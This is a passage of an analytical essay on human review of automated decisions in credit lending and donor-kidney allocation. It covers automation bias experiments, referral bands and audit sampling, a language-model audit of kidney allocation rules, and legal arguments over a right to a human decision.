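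This is strong evidence that a professional's presence doesn't by itself stop discrimination. It is weaker evidence of how well reviewers find errors in individual files, because participants saw only six facts about each applicant and could not check any of them. The stakes were also low, because bankers earned an average of €4.40. In follow-up interviews, participants said they put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and this would probably affect real lending at least as much.

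### Underwriters against an automated system

In a more realistic test, a large US car lender that introduced automated underwriting in 2013 randomly assigned each application to either the new system or a human underwriter. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) compares the results using around 140,000 loans, which came from about two million applications from 4,000 dealerships.

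Jansen and colleagues found that the profit on automated loans was 2.7 percentage points higher than the 26.4% on human-underwritten loans. Automated loans were also 1.6 percentage points less likely to default, a relative reduction of 6.8%. But borrowers paid about 0.44 percentage points more interest on them, so part of the lender's extra profit came from borrowers.

The underwriters' incentives explain some of the difference. The lender had stricter terms for high-risk borrowers whose loans exceeded 125% of the car's value. Underwriters who wanted to win a dealer's business could offer a risky borrower a competitive rate just below that limit, and they appear to have done so. Among loans just under the limit, the automated ones were eight percentage points less likely to have defaulted after three years.

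In the US experiment, people did about as well as the system on simple, low-risk loans and worse on risky and complex ones, according to the published summary of *Rise of the Machines*. HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, argues that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous lending decisions. The two claims are compatible if "complex" means that many facts interact, which people are poor at weighing together, and "ambiguous" means that an important fact is missing, which a person can ask about.

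The experiment also compared two separate processes, and nobody reviewed the automated results. An underwriter who would do worse than the system on her own can still improve its decisions if she has information it lacks.

People may also have an advantage when conditions change suddenly. In *When Models Fail*, Khoei (2025) studied almost 180,000 car loans from the finance arms of Nissan and Volkswagen, whose use of automation jumped at certain credit scores. She compared borrowers just above and just below those scores to estimate the effect of automation on otherwise similar people. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, automation made no significant difference to defaults. For loans made after the pandemic began, she estimated that it raised the chance of default within three years by 14.3 percentage points.

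That figure seems too large for a sample in which only 2.7% of all loans defaulted within three years. Crossing one of the credit score cutoffs raised the chance of automated approval by only about eight percentage points, and the method attributes the whole difference in defaults to this small share of loans. The difference in default rates between borrowers on either side of the cutoff was therefore probably nearer one point. The direction of the result is more credible than its size, since lenders that automated everything also did worse than those that kept some underwriters.

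Khoei found that the human underwriters responded to the pandemic by lending less against each car and for shorter periods, which compensated for a fault in the rule in each application they handled. The lenders' managers could have achieved much the same by tightening the automatic limits, if they had noticed the problem as quickly. Lenders that used both methods sent only slightly more applications to their underwriters, who had little time to spare.

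### Lenders who can change a computed result

The studies most relevant to overrides examine people who see a system's recommendation and can change it. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) ran an experiment with 428 companies that let business customers pay for goods later. All used a platform that scored the customers and recommended a credit limit for each. The researchers gave half the companies a slider for raising or lowering the recommended limit to reflect their own expertise and private information.

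Companies with the slider departed further from the recommendations, and their customers' payments and credit scores improved more than those of the control group. The improvement in credit risk came entirely from private firms that published no accounts and had no social media presence. The slider made no detectable difference for better-documented customers. When companies competed for a customer, those with the slider took on worse credit risks but received more orders.

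This pattern suggests that people improve a score when they know something it leaves out. Companies were also more likely to have recorded a comment about the customers whose limits they changed most. But lending differed from the recommended limit by an average of 62%, so many companies already had some discretion without the slider. The trial therefore compared more discretion with less. It lasted only a few months, and one of the researchers sat on the platform's advisory board.

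A Chinese lender to small businesses gives its loan officers much more power. It relied on experts until 2020 and on AI alone from 2021. In mid-2023 it brought people back, because a cap on interest rates had led the AI to refuse so many applicants that the business could not grow. An officer now reads the AI's recommendation, talks to the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the final decision. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) analyses about 18,500 loans that officers approved in 2024.

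In 61% of those loans, the AI had recommended a refusal. The officers were also more generous than the AI in their terms.

| Average terms | AI's recommendation | Officer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Credit limit | 126,947 yuan | 161,846 yuan |
| Interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Length | 16.6 months | 24.6 months |

Chen and colleagues estimated that the officers' terms produced more profit than the AI's in 52% of cases, but that their average effect was a loss of about 0.5% of the money lent. A lender that counted only how often its officers beat the AI would miss this loss. The officers' good decisions gained modest amounts, while a few bad ones lost a great deal. After the researchers trimmed the most extreme cases, the best result was a gain of 11% and the worst was a loss of 27%.

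The loss is also an estimate, because the researchers had to assume how much each customer would have borrowed and repaid on the AI's terms. For loans that the AI would have refused, they compared the officer's terms with those the AI would have set if it had approved them, so the result does not show whether refusing would have been better. The estimate also leaves out applicants whom officers turned down. Lower interest rates reduced the lender's profit but helped the borrowers.

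The study is more informative about when officers do well. They added more value when their notes contained facts such as a family's willingness to help with repayments or the reason for a lawsuit. They added less when they had personal ties to the borrower, when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, and late on Fridays, when weekly targets were due. Results were slightly worse at busy times and in the half-hour before dinner. They suffered more when the industry was unfamiliar or the borrower had loans from other lenders.

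### Clinicians with scores and computed advice

The best-known evidence from transplantation is observational. Since March 2012, every offer of a donor kidney in the US has included the Kidney Donor Profile Index, a percentage that is higher for kidneys likely to fail sooner. It was meant to improve on an older system that sorted donors into "standard" and "expanded criteria". Sunjae Bae and colleagues compared roughly 58,000 kidneys recovered in the two years before and the two years after the change. The share that went unused barely changed, from 18.1% to 18.3%.

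But the odds of going unused rose by 42% (95% confidence interval 7% to 89%) for kidneys that counted as standard under the old system and scored above 85 on the new index. These kidneys were no worse than before, and patients who received one were less likely to die than patients who stayed on dialysis waiting for a better one. This suggests that some surgeons reacted more to the score than to the organ, although a high score was not an instruction to decline the kidney and other changes in those years could have played a part.

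Where evidence on transplant clinicians is missing, experiments on other clinicians have to substitute for it. In a 2023 *JAMA* trial, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 US hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute breathing failure from short case descriptions. On their own, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Advice from an ordinary AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, but advice from a model the researchers had deliberately biased lowered it by 11.3.

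Because the loss was about four times the gain, the clinicians would have benefited overall only if the biased model had handled fewer than about one case in five (2.9 / 14.2). The trial also supports the early aviation research. The clinicians had the patient's history, examination findings and X-ray, which were enough for most of them to reach the right answer without help.

Experience offers some protection against a system's errors. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, also in 2023, showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI. All of them did well when the suggested rating was correct. When it was wrong, the least experienced gave the correct rating for only 20% of the images, and even the most experienced did so for only 46%.

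A surgeon considering a liver might do better than these clinicians, because she can phone the donor hospital and someone will inspect the organ before the operation, but she might do worse because she has 45 minutes to decide, possibly at night. Experiments with written cases can't show which is true. Transplant services could test this safely by showing surgeons past offers with the outcomes removed and the scores altered on some of them.

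### Explanations

The evidence so far on whether explanations help reviewers is disappointing. An explanation of why the system reached its result can give a reviewer something to check, such as an open debt. But Sargeant and colleagues cite several studies in which explanations made people more likely to accept a system's advice whether or not it was correct.

In the *JAMA* trial, some clinicians also saw images showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the AI. When the model was biased, these images often showed that it relied on irrelevant features. The biased model reduced accuracy by 9.1 points among clinicians who saw the images and by 11.3 points among those who did not, a difference that could have been due to chance. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, every participant who used AI saw how each characteristic, including gender where the system used it, had affected an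 applicant's grade. This did not prevent discrimination.

An explanation of a credit refusal is more useful to the applicant than to the reviewer, because the applicant knows whether any debt it cites exists and the reviewer may not.

### Judging first

A reviewer who forms her own view before seeing the score cannot simply adopt the system's. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested designs that made people think before accepting AI advice, including one that asked for a decision first. Participants using these designs followed wrong advice less often than those who received the advice with an explanation. They also gave the most effective designs the worst ratings, so a lender that chooses software by staff preference might pick a less effective design.

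In a later study that qualifies this result, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) found that veterinary radiologists who recorded a provisional opinion before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. The study included only 19 radiologists, but the finding makes sense because people dislike abandoning an opinion they have just written down.

Having reviewers judge a case before they see the system's result therefore reduces automation bias but may increase distrust. It suits a system that is often wrong, or a reviewer who has information the system lacks. When a score is accurate and the reviewer has only the same file, it could lead reviewers to overturn more correct results. Some US car lenders already do something similar, because the analysts who receive referred applications can't fully see why the system referred them.

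### Encouragement, written reasons and accountability

Employers can also tell reviewers to question the system. *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate AI recommendations critically. This would suit staff who accept too many recommendations. The bankers in the European experiment were already ignoring good advice, so encouraging them to disagree more would probably have cost them money.

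Requiring written reasons is a more targeted approach, since it makes reviewers state any information they have that the system lacks. At the Chinese lender, longer comments were associated with better results. But the officers may have written more because they had learned more about the borrower, in which case requiring longer comments from officers with nothing to add would achieve little. A lender could test whether requiring reasons helps by doing so for a random half of its overrides.

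There is better evidence that people work harder when someone can check their judgement. *The Incentive Effect of Scores* (Paravisini and Schoar, 2015) reports a randomised trial at a bank that lent to small businesses. Giving the bank's credit committees a computed score made them more productive and the loans more profitable. It also led the committees to resolve more difficult cases themselves instead of passing them to a manager (Innovations for Poverty Action, 2014).

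In one part of the trial, the committees made their decisions without the score but knew that it would arrive later. Paravisini and Schoar (2013), in *The Information and Agency Effects of Scores*, reported that the committees' output still rose. The committees had no new information, so the likely reason is that the bank would soon be able to compare their decisions with the score. This fits older research, in which students in a flight simulation from 2000 made fewer automation bias errors when they had to answer for their accuracy.

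The trial is more than a decade old, and its committees used a much simpler tool than today's systems. The Chinese data partly support it. On 1 July 2024 the lender began explicitly counting defaults over the previous 12 months when it assessed its officers. Chen and colleagues found that the officers then made better use of what they learned from applicants, and that personal ties and weekly targets became less harmful. However, complex applications and tiredness became more harmful, perhaps because the officers had more to think about. Falling behind colleagues remained as harmful as before.

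### Feedback on past overrides

The bankers and recruiters in the European experiment complained that they never learned whether their decisions, or the AI's, had turned out well. Without that feedback, reviewers cannot tell whether they trust the system too much or too little. Unlike most of the other aids, feedback should in principle reduce both excessive and insufficient trust.

In lending, the feedback is one-sided. An underwriter who overturns a refusal will hear about it if the customer defaults, but if she wrongly confirms a refusal, the customer goes elsewhere and nobody tells her. An underwriter who learns only from defaults will gradually become too strict, and her record will seem to improve. Transplant teams have the same difficulty with livers they decline, unless the service tells them how each liver performed in the patient who received it.

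A lender can correct some of this by using the blind second decisions it would need anyway to estimate its error rate. If it discussed the results with its staff, each reviewer could see how many errors she had corrected, missed and introduced. Few reviewers ever see these numbers, which are used to measure net value.

### Language models as assistants

Trials with doctors show that a language model can improve their work or make it worse. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a 2025 preprint, Selin Everett and colleagues gave 70 clinicians difficult diagnostic cases. Some saw the model's opinion before giving their own and others saw it afterwards. In both groups, the model then set out where the two opinions agreed and disagreed. Clinicians who saw the model's opinion first scored 85% on average and those who saw it second scored 82%, which was not a significant difference. Clinicians using ordinary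 reference sources scored 75%.

The model alone scored 90%, so the clinicians gained mainly by accepting good advice. The same year, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues reported a trial in Pakistan that tested what happens when the advice is bad. All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half received advice containing deliberate errors in three of six cases. They scored about 73%, while doctors who received error-free advice scored about 85%.

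Both trials used versions of GPT-4, which newer models have since surpassed. A better model will give bad advice less often, but doctors may be less prepared for the bad advice it does give. For a loan reviewer, it is probably safer to have the model look for evidence against the score, which she can check in the file more easily than a general opinion that the applicant is a poor risk.

### When the applicant brings new facts

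All the lending experiments study people who handle applications as they arrive. Some researchers, including Green (2022) in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, have drawn pessimistic conclusions about oversight in general from these experiments. Review after a complaint differs in ways that should make it more effective, even when the same staff do it.

First, errors are more common among the cases reviewed. In the earlier example of a lender that refused 10,000 people, 155 appealed, and 60 of them had been wrongly refused. If the reviewers from the start of this section, who correct 30% of errors and spoil 2.1% of correct results, decided these appeals, they would correct 18 wrongful refusals and wrongly approve two applicants. When the same reviewers checked every decision by a system with a 5% error rate, they added more errors than they corrected.

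Reviewers' error rates might change, since a sympathetic reviewer may approve people she should refuse. But she would have to grant 18 of the 95 unjustified appeals to do as much harm as good.

A complaint can include information that the system lacked, such as proof that a debt has been repaid. The reviewer also learns that someone disputes the result and why, which gives her a reason for doubt that most reviewers of routine files do not have.

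The Chinese lender provides the closest evidence, because its officers heard from applicants after the AI had made its recommendation. The information they gained was more valuable when they overrode a refusal than when they agreed with an approval. The effects were small, ranging from about 0.2% to 0.9% of the amount lent, depending on the kind of information. The officers spoke to every applicant, not just those with a grievance, and worked for a company that wanted to lend more.

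A lender could measure how much the new evidence in complaints helps reviewers correct errors. It could give each complaint to two reviewers, one with the applicant's new evidence and one with only the original file, and have a third person with all the documents judge both decisions. If the reviewers with new evidence corrected far more errors, the lender should make evidence easier to send. If they did no better, the problem would lie with the reviewers or with their freedom to disagree with the system.

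## Choosing which cases a person should see

Reviewing complaints works better than reviewing every decision, partly because disputed decisions are more likely to be wrong. A lender can seek the same advantage before anyone complains by having staff read only the applications where they are most likely to make a difference. In this approach, which researchers call deferral, the system decides the clear cases and passes the rest to a person.

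### Two thresholds around the cut-off

The simplest form of deferral is a referral band. If p is an applicant's estimated risk of default, the lender chooses a threshold L below its cut-off and a threshold H above it:

- accept if p ≤ L
- refer to an underwriter if L < p < H
- refuse if p ≥ H

*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) applies the same rule to suspected fraud, where a system approves a payment, sends it to an analyst or blocks it.

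A small new fact can change the result for an application near the cut-off, but these are also the applications on which the lender has least to lose. With the figures from the first section, its expected profit on a loan is £200 − £2,500p, where p is the probability of default. That is a gain of £12.50 when p is 7.5% and a loss of £12.50 when p is 8.5%. A 15-minute review costs about £10, so it pays only if the underwriter learns something the model did not have.

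Suppose a lender receives 10,000 applications a week, and 300 of them fall in each one-point band of estimated risk between 4% and 12%. Its three underwriters have a combined 6,750 working minutes a week.

| Referral band | Applications referred | Minutes per file |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5% to 8.5% | 300 | 22.5 |
| 7% to 9% | 600 | 11.3 |
| 6% to 10% | 1,200 | 5.6 |
| 4% to 12% | 2,400 | 2.8 |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 0.7 |

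If a careful review takes 15 minutes, the underwriters can handle 450 files, which allows a band from 7.25% to 8.75%. With a wider band, they would review more applications but have less time for each one.

A fixed band also assumes that people do best on the cases the model finds hardest, which may be untrue. Under a more refined method, learning to defer, the lender estimates for each type of case how much harm the system's mistakes and the person's mistakes would do. It refers a case if

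expected harm from the system > expected harm from the person + cost of the review

An underwriter who is good at judging irregular incomes would then see self-employed applicants even when their scores were far from the cut-off. But to assign cases this way, the lender needs reliable records of when its staff were right. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) adds that referring a case has a greater downside when other files are already waiting. Reviewers' accuracy also varies. Most methods treat it as constant, according to *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026), which instead models reviewers who improve as they settle into the work and get worse as they tire.

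### Errors far from the cut-off

An estimate far from the cut-off shows only that the facts on file strongly support one decision. If one of those facts is false, the system can be wrong even when its estimate is far from the cut-off.

The man with the repaid debt has an estimated risk of 9%, which is outside both the 7.5–8.5% band and the wider one that the underwriters could manage. The website refuses him, and an underwriter who might have phoned him about the debt never sees his file. A larger error would move his estimate even further from the bands. With a correct record it would be 6.8%, but a false entry that added 1.0 to the sum in the formula, instead of 0.30, would raise it to 16.6%. An error can also put an estimate below the bands, so an applicant whose largest debt is missing from the file may get an estimate of 3% and a loan he can't repay.

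Widening the band of borderline scores that a person reviews is an inefficient way to find errors in the clear cases, because most of the extra decisions will be correct. It is better for the lender to check a random sample of the clear cases and to review any case on request.

### Sampling the clear cases

Suppose 3,500 of the 10,000 applicants are above the band and are refused, 70 of them (2%) because of false data. If the underwriters check 100 randomly chosen refusals a week against bank statements and other outside evidence, they will find about two wrong ones each week. After ten weeks they will have found about 20 in 1,000, which puts the error rate between roughly 1.3% and 3.1% with 95% confidence. The refusals have to be chosen at random, or at least with known probabilities, because the error rate among suspicious-looking files would be a poor guide to the rate among the others.

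Sampling is much better for estimating how many applicants are wrongly refused than for finding each of them. The man has a one in 35 chance of being picked, and over those ten weeks the lender would wrongly refuse about 680 applicants whom nobody checked. But once a sampled file reveals an outdated entry, the lender can search its other refusals for the same kind of error, as it can after a successful appeal. The ICO warns that errors such as out-of-date data can quickly affect large numbers of people.

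The checks also take underwriters' time. At 15 minutes each, 100 checks take 1,500 minutes, so the lender has to refer 100 fewer borderline cases or hire someone. Deng used simulated audits to calculate this trade-off for three sets of financial-crime data. The system could automate 84%, 67% and 81% of cases, but the total workload for people was 24%, 46% and 43%, because analysts had to audit some automated cases as well as decide the rest. Too few audits delayed automation, while too many eventually created more work than they saved.

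Lenders could usefully copy Deng's rule that people keep deciding every case in a score range until random audits show that the error rate for automatic decisions in that range is below a set limit. Automation then depends on evidence about results as well as the model's confidence. Audit results take time to arrive, so the evidence is always somewhat old, and Deng proves that no amount of past auditing can guarantee today's error rate without an assumption about how fast it changes. The method has not yet been tested in a working fraud department, and lenders would find it harder to use for refusals, because refused applicants have no repayment record on the loan.

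The man at 9% can ask for a review however far he is from the cut-off. In the UK, he keeps that right even if the lender has people check a sample of cases. The ICO expects meaningful human involvement in every decision, and its draft guidance rejects ad hoc spot checks because they leave some decisions unchecked. Refusals outside the band are therefore still solely automated. Oddly, this gives the man a right to a second look under these rules, but not the applicant at 8.4% whom an underwriter refuses after a proper review.

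Sorting people for review can itself be a decision. In one of its examples, the ICO counts a hospital system that sorts incoming patients by predicted risk, without meaningful human involvement, as automated decision-making. A lender's referral rule has less serious effects, but an applicant who waits a week for an underwriter could lose a flat they would have secured with an instant acceptance.

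### Hiding an uncertain prediction or adding a warning

Some lenders have a person make every decision with a model's advice, but they can still treat uncertain cases differently. Sargeant and colleagues compare two ways to do this. Under selective abstention, the software withholds an uncertain prediction and the loan officer decides without it. Under selective friction, the officer sees the uncertain prediction with a yellow flag as a warning.

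Both designs need a measure of uncertainty. Sargeant and colleagues use entropy:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Entropy is 0 when the model puts the risk at 0% or 100%, and reaches its maximum of 1 at 50%. The imaginary lender only divides applicants into high and low risk. For a lender with a cut-off at 8%, entropy would flag the wrong people. An applicant at 40% scores 0.97, although the lender would refuse him anyway, while one exactly at the cut-off scores only 0.40. This lender should measure uncertainty about which side of its cut-off the applicant is on, though neither that measure nor entropy would detect the false debt.

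Abstention mainly burdens people for whom the model has little or poor data. Applicants from groups that lenders have historically excluded often have thin credit histories, so more of the model's predictions about them are uncertain. These applicants wait longer, and their outcomes depend more on which officer reads the file, even if they are as creditworthy as applicants who get a faster, automated decision. The officer also doesn't see the model's prediction, which may have been useful despite being uncertain.

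Warnings keep everyone in the same process, but the same groups are flagged. An officer in a hurry may treat a flag as a reason to refuse. Sargeant and colleagues worry most about applicants whom the model rates as low risk but flags, and whom the officer then refuses. They doubt that overrides generally help disadvantaged applicants, citing research by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang in which most overrides were no better than random. That research studied bail judges, so it is weaker evidence about lenders than they suggest.

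Sargeant and colleagues prefer warnings mainly for legal reasons. Under the UK's Equality Act 2010, a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. A lender would find abstention hard to justify if it could have recalibrated the model or shown a warning instead. Sargeant and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows whether warnings lead to better decisions.

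Neither design clearly passes the UK test of meaningful human involvement. With warnings, the officer sees the prediction and its weakness and can disagree, which looks meaningful, but if she agrees almost every time, she may be rubber-stamping. With abstention, she must decide the uncertain cases herself, but she may accept the confident predictions without reviewing them, and those decisions would then be solely automated. Since the ICO applies its conditions to each decision, careful review of some cases can't make up for a lack of review in others. Sargeant and colleagues recommend recording the model's uncertainty, whether a flag appeared, and why the officer agreed or disagreed.

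### Reading 113 rules instead of 21,574 kidneys

People can also review the rules a system uses to decide. Pollack and colleagues tried this for the choice described earlier, whether to keep a donor kidney in the normal order of offers or consider placing it out of sequence.

Their models estimate p, the chance that a hospital will accept the kidney within the first 100 offers. Keeping a kidney in sequence when no hospital accepts it early has a penalty of 1, because the kidney may go to waste. Sending it out of sequence when a hospital would have accepted it early has a penalty of β, because this bypasses patients unfairly. The expected penalty is 1 − p for keeping the kidney in sequence and βp for sending it out of sequence, and the two are equal when p = 1 / (1 + β). The researchers set β at 0.5, so a kidney should stay in sequence if p is at least two-thirds.

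The system extracts readable rules from past decisions and gives each a 99% confidence interval for early acceptance. One rule covers badly scarred kidneys with damaged blood vessels and a score above 90.5 on the Kidney Donor Profile Index. Its interval is 3% to 7%, far below the two-thirds threshold, so the system recommends going out of sequence. For another group the interval is 49% to 71%, which includes the threshold, so the system makes no recommendation. This method refers cases when the estimate is close to the threshold, as a fixed referral band does, but also when there is too little evidence.

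In one study, a system used two models, each with its own rules, to assess kidneys. It made a recommendation if both models gave the same high-confidence result, or if only one model's result was high-confidence. In a test on 21,574 kidneys, it resolved 93.5% and deferred the other 1,393 (6.5%). A more complex model handled the deferred kidneys in place of a clinician, so the study does not show how well people would have done.

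It does show that a system can keep cases that a person should see. When both models were confident and agreed, the recommendation matched what had happened for 85% of kidneys. When only one was confident, it matched for 57% or 61%, depending on the model. The complex model was correct for 70% of the deferred kidneys, which suggests that the system kept harder cases than it deferred. Requiring both models to agree would have deferred 4,453 kidneys, more than three times as many.

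Pollack and colleagues propose that clinicians audit the 113 rules that produced the recommendations instead of 21,574 separate organs. At two hours per rule, the audit would take 226 hours, whereas reviewing each organ for 15 minutes would take almost 5,400. An auditor can keep a rule, refer the kidneys it covers to clinicians for individual decisions, or flag it for the opposite action.

So far the audit is only a proof of concept. A language-model agent based on GPT-6 carried it out, choosing its own literature and devising its own criteria. It kept 62 rules, referred 43 and flagged eight. It wrote specific reasons for the eight flagged rules and several of the referred ones, and sorted the rest by type. The researchers had encouraged it to be permissive about keeping and reversing rules. Clinicians have yet to validate the results. If they agreed with all of them, the system could still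 automate decisions on 81% of the test kidneys, leaving about 4,100 for people to decide.

All eight flagged rules would send kidneys out of sequence, and the agent proposed keeping those kidneys in sequence. Six of the rules concern donors with high creatinine, which may indicate a sudden kidney injury. Recent studies suggest that such kidneys do not necessarily fail sooner after a transplant, so hospitals may have been too cautious in refusing them. Past decisions are not ground truth, because hospitals may have made the wrong choice.

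But the proposed reversal does not necessarily follow, because the models predict whether hospitals will accept a kidney, and past refusals are good evidence of that even if they were medically mistaken. If hospitals keep refusing these kidneys, leaving them in the normal order could waste them. In discussing one of the rules, Pollack and colleagues recognise that hospitals would also have to change their behaviour.

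### What each kind of review can catch

Someone reading the kidney rules, without seeing any cases, can notice details that a coordinator placing one kidney would have no reason to ask about. One rule applies only to kidneys recovered up to 2019, so it cannot help with any future donor. Another depends partly on whether the donor's records list California.

| Problem | Reviewing the case | Reviewing the rule |
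|---|---|---|
| A repaid debt is still on file as open | Can find it with outside evidence | Cannot find it |
| A rule reflects outdated practice | Rarely reveals it | Can find it |
| The score omits a dangerous feature of an illness | The patient's doctor may know about it | Can find it if someone asks what is missing |
| Two sensible rules give a poor result together | May reveal it in one case | Easy to miss if people read each rule separately |

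Rule review also requires rules that people can read. The readable system's average decision cost was 9.1% higher than the complex model's. That increase is small enough to accept if clinicians find faults in the rules, but it brings no benefit if nobody reads them.

Different people are answerable under the two kinds of review. An underwriter who refuses an application can explain what she considered, and her manager can check her notes. A clinician who approves a rule answers for every kidney it covers, and one combination of rules covered 2,077 kidneys in the test. If a rule later proves harmful, the coordinator can say that she followed an approved rule, and the clinician can say that he never saw the kidney. To prevent this, a transplant service could record who approved each rule, the evidence for it and when the approval expires, and make the coordinator responsible for checking that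 the rule fits the organ. A named person has to sign even if a language model helps with the reading.

Approving a rule is part of designing the system, so it does not make the decisions under that rule human decisions. Even if experts had approved every rule in a lender's model, the lender would still be obliged to have a reviewer open the file of the man with the repaid debt.

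## Whether people are owed a human decision

Some lawyers and philosophers think a lender would owe a refused applicant a human decision, out of justice or respect, even if its automated system made fewer mistakes than its staff. Others think that a right to a human decision gives people little and can make them worse off.

### The argument from individual justice

The argument for the right has three premises and a conclusion:

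1. Institutions owe each person a judgement on that person's own circumstances.
2. Nobody can write a rule in advance that covers every circumstance that matters.
3. Only a person can recognise what the rule missed and answer for the response.
4. A person must therefore be able to decide.

Reuben Binns, a computer scientist at Oxford, calls the underlying idea individual justice, which means assessing each case on its own merits. Green cites him for the view that this requires human judgement when a decision involves ethics and context. Green also writes that judges, teachers and social workers have long had to balance treating everyone alike with responding to each person's situation, and that more of one usually means less of the other.

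The conclusion requires only a reviewer who can change the result when an applicant asks, not a person who makes every decision. But the argument doesn't account for the harm mistakes cause. Someone could accept all three premises and still reject the right because they believe reviewers would wrong more people than they helped.

### Do people have a claim to individual judgement?

Human decision-makers generalise too. An underwriter who trusts an applicant because he has a permanent job is relying on what she knows about other people with permanent jobs. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, points out that governments require seat belts and vaccinations based on evidence about whole populations. He writes mainly about state decisions, such as those on welfare and bail, but much of his argument applies to lenders.

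He takes a narrower version of the claim more seriously, and adapts an example from the philosopher Martin Smith to explain it. A laptop's screen is blue 90% of the time. Its owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue now because it usually is. A friend walking past believes it because she can see it. Both beliefs are reasonable, but only the friend's would have been different if the screen had been another colour.

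Huq thinks this difference matters when the state blames someone for a past act, and much less when it makes a prediction. A lender estimating default risk is making a prediction, so it has to use evidence about other borrowers. But whether the man repaid his debt is a past fact. If the lender told him that 90% of people with similar records still owed the money, he could fairly reply that it should look at his bank statement. He has a strong claim to a judgement based on his own evidence, but that doesn't give him a claim to a human judge, because software could read the statement.

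### Can only a person see what the rule missed?

Huq accepts that rules leave things out, but disputes that this entitles people to a human decision. Lawmakers sometimes exclude facts on purpose. For example, they set a speed limit of 50 miles an hour instead of telling motorists to drive reasonably, and a driver can't escape the limit by proving that the road was empty. If a score omits something by mistake, Huq would rather correct the score for everyone than have reviewers correct one result at a time, which could delay fixing the score itself.

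But repairing the system can take years, and statisticians may never have enough data on a feature that only a few patients share. A reviewer can help those patients in the meantime. Huq himself accepts that individual reviews may help reveal faults in a system.

The claim that only a person can recognise a missing fact is weaker now than when the EU adopted the GDPR in 2016, because a language model, unlike a logistic model, can process a letter. If it received the man's bank statement, it might well detect the final repayment, which a hurried reviewer could miss.

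But recognising the fact may not be enough. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) criticise the argument that machines should replace people because human judgement is so flawed, replying that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. For example, software could extract the dates of a hospital stay from an applicant's letter, but the lender would still have to decide whether it is fair to hold the missed payments against him.

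Someone also has to answer for the decision. A manager can question an underwriter about her reasons, and a court can call her as a witness. In *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems*, Lazcoz and de Hert (2022) argue that the more important purpose of human intervention is to keep organisations responsible for what their systems do. But a bank can answer for its software without having an employee decide each case. Responsibility is therefore a good reason to have people in charge of a system, but a weaker one for giving every applicant a human decision.

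### Huq's case against the right

Huq tests his view against a real case from a book by the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Catherine Taylor, of Arkansas, could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. No one found the error until a conscientious person looked into the result.

Huq does not deny that such cases are troubling, but he asks what would happen if everyone who was refused a benefit could demand a human decision. Reviewers would correct some errors and introduce others. The people who appealed might be those with the most money or education rather than those with the strongest cases. Some would lie, and reviewers could not always tell. If a reviewer then granted a benefit to someone who did not qualify, a needier person might go without. Restricting appeals to people who narrowly missed the threshold would reduce the number of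 reviews, but the remaining reviews would have the same problems.

Huq's main example of human inconsistency is sentencing in US federal courts. Judges had to follow sentencing guidelines, which he describes as a very simple algorithm, until the Supreme Court made them advisory in 2005. Differences between judges then increased sharply, and in some places almost doubled. According to one study he cites, a defendant could receive a sentence six months longer just because a harsh judge happened to get the case. Some studies also found wider racial gaps.

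Lenders face the same problem. If one underwriter approves 30% of the applications in a referral band and a colleague approves 50% of similar ones, at least one applicant in five would get a different decision depending on who opened the file. But a consistent rule can still be unjust, as it would be if all judges imposed the same excessive sentence. Huq also accepts that differences between judges do not by themselves prove that a system is flawed.

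Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", enforceable in court, in place of a right to a human decision. In statistics, a score is well calibrated if its estimates match what happens. Huq's idea also includes fair procedure, privacy and equality. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, endorses this right in *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review. He argues that people should have the better decision, whether it comes from a person or a machine.

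Calibration would not help the man with the repaid debt. Suppose the model puts 1,000 applicants at 9% and 90 of them default, as predicted. Twenty of the 1,000 could still have false debts on file and a true risk of 6.8%, as long as the true risk of the other 980 averaged slightly over 9%. An audit might reveal that such errors exist, but someone would still need to correct each of the 20 records. Huq's alternative is therefore better suited to fixing a faulty rule than to correcting an error in an individual case.

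Much of his evidence also concerns judges and probation officers who used their own judgement to depart from a calculated result. It is weaker evidence about a reviewer who has just received proof that an entry is false.

### A right to contest instead

Other critics of the right do not share Huq's preference for better machines. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, concludes that the right has failed to ensure accurate decisions or protect dignity. He wants the law to strengthen people's own ability to act, and thinks that putting humans in the loop is no longer enough to do this.

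In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue that individuals should have a right to contest AI decisions. They model it on due process, the US legal principle that the state must give people notice and a fair hearing before depriving them of something important. They want this right in addition to rules on how organisations design and govern their systems.

A right to contest a decision differs slightly from a right to a human decision. If the lender's software accepted the man's proof of repayment and corrected his file, he would have contested the refusal successfully without a human reviewer. He would need a person if the software rejected the proof, because having the same software check it again would be of little use.

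### Dignity and the chance to be heard

Supporters of a right to a human decision often say that purely automated decisions dehumanise people. Lazcoz and de Hert describe a comparison with Franz Kafka's novel *The Trial*, in which Joseph K. is at the mercy of an unreasonable authority after his arrest. The comparison is awkward for these supporters because the authority in the novel consists entirely of people.

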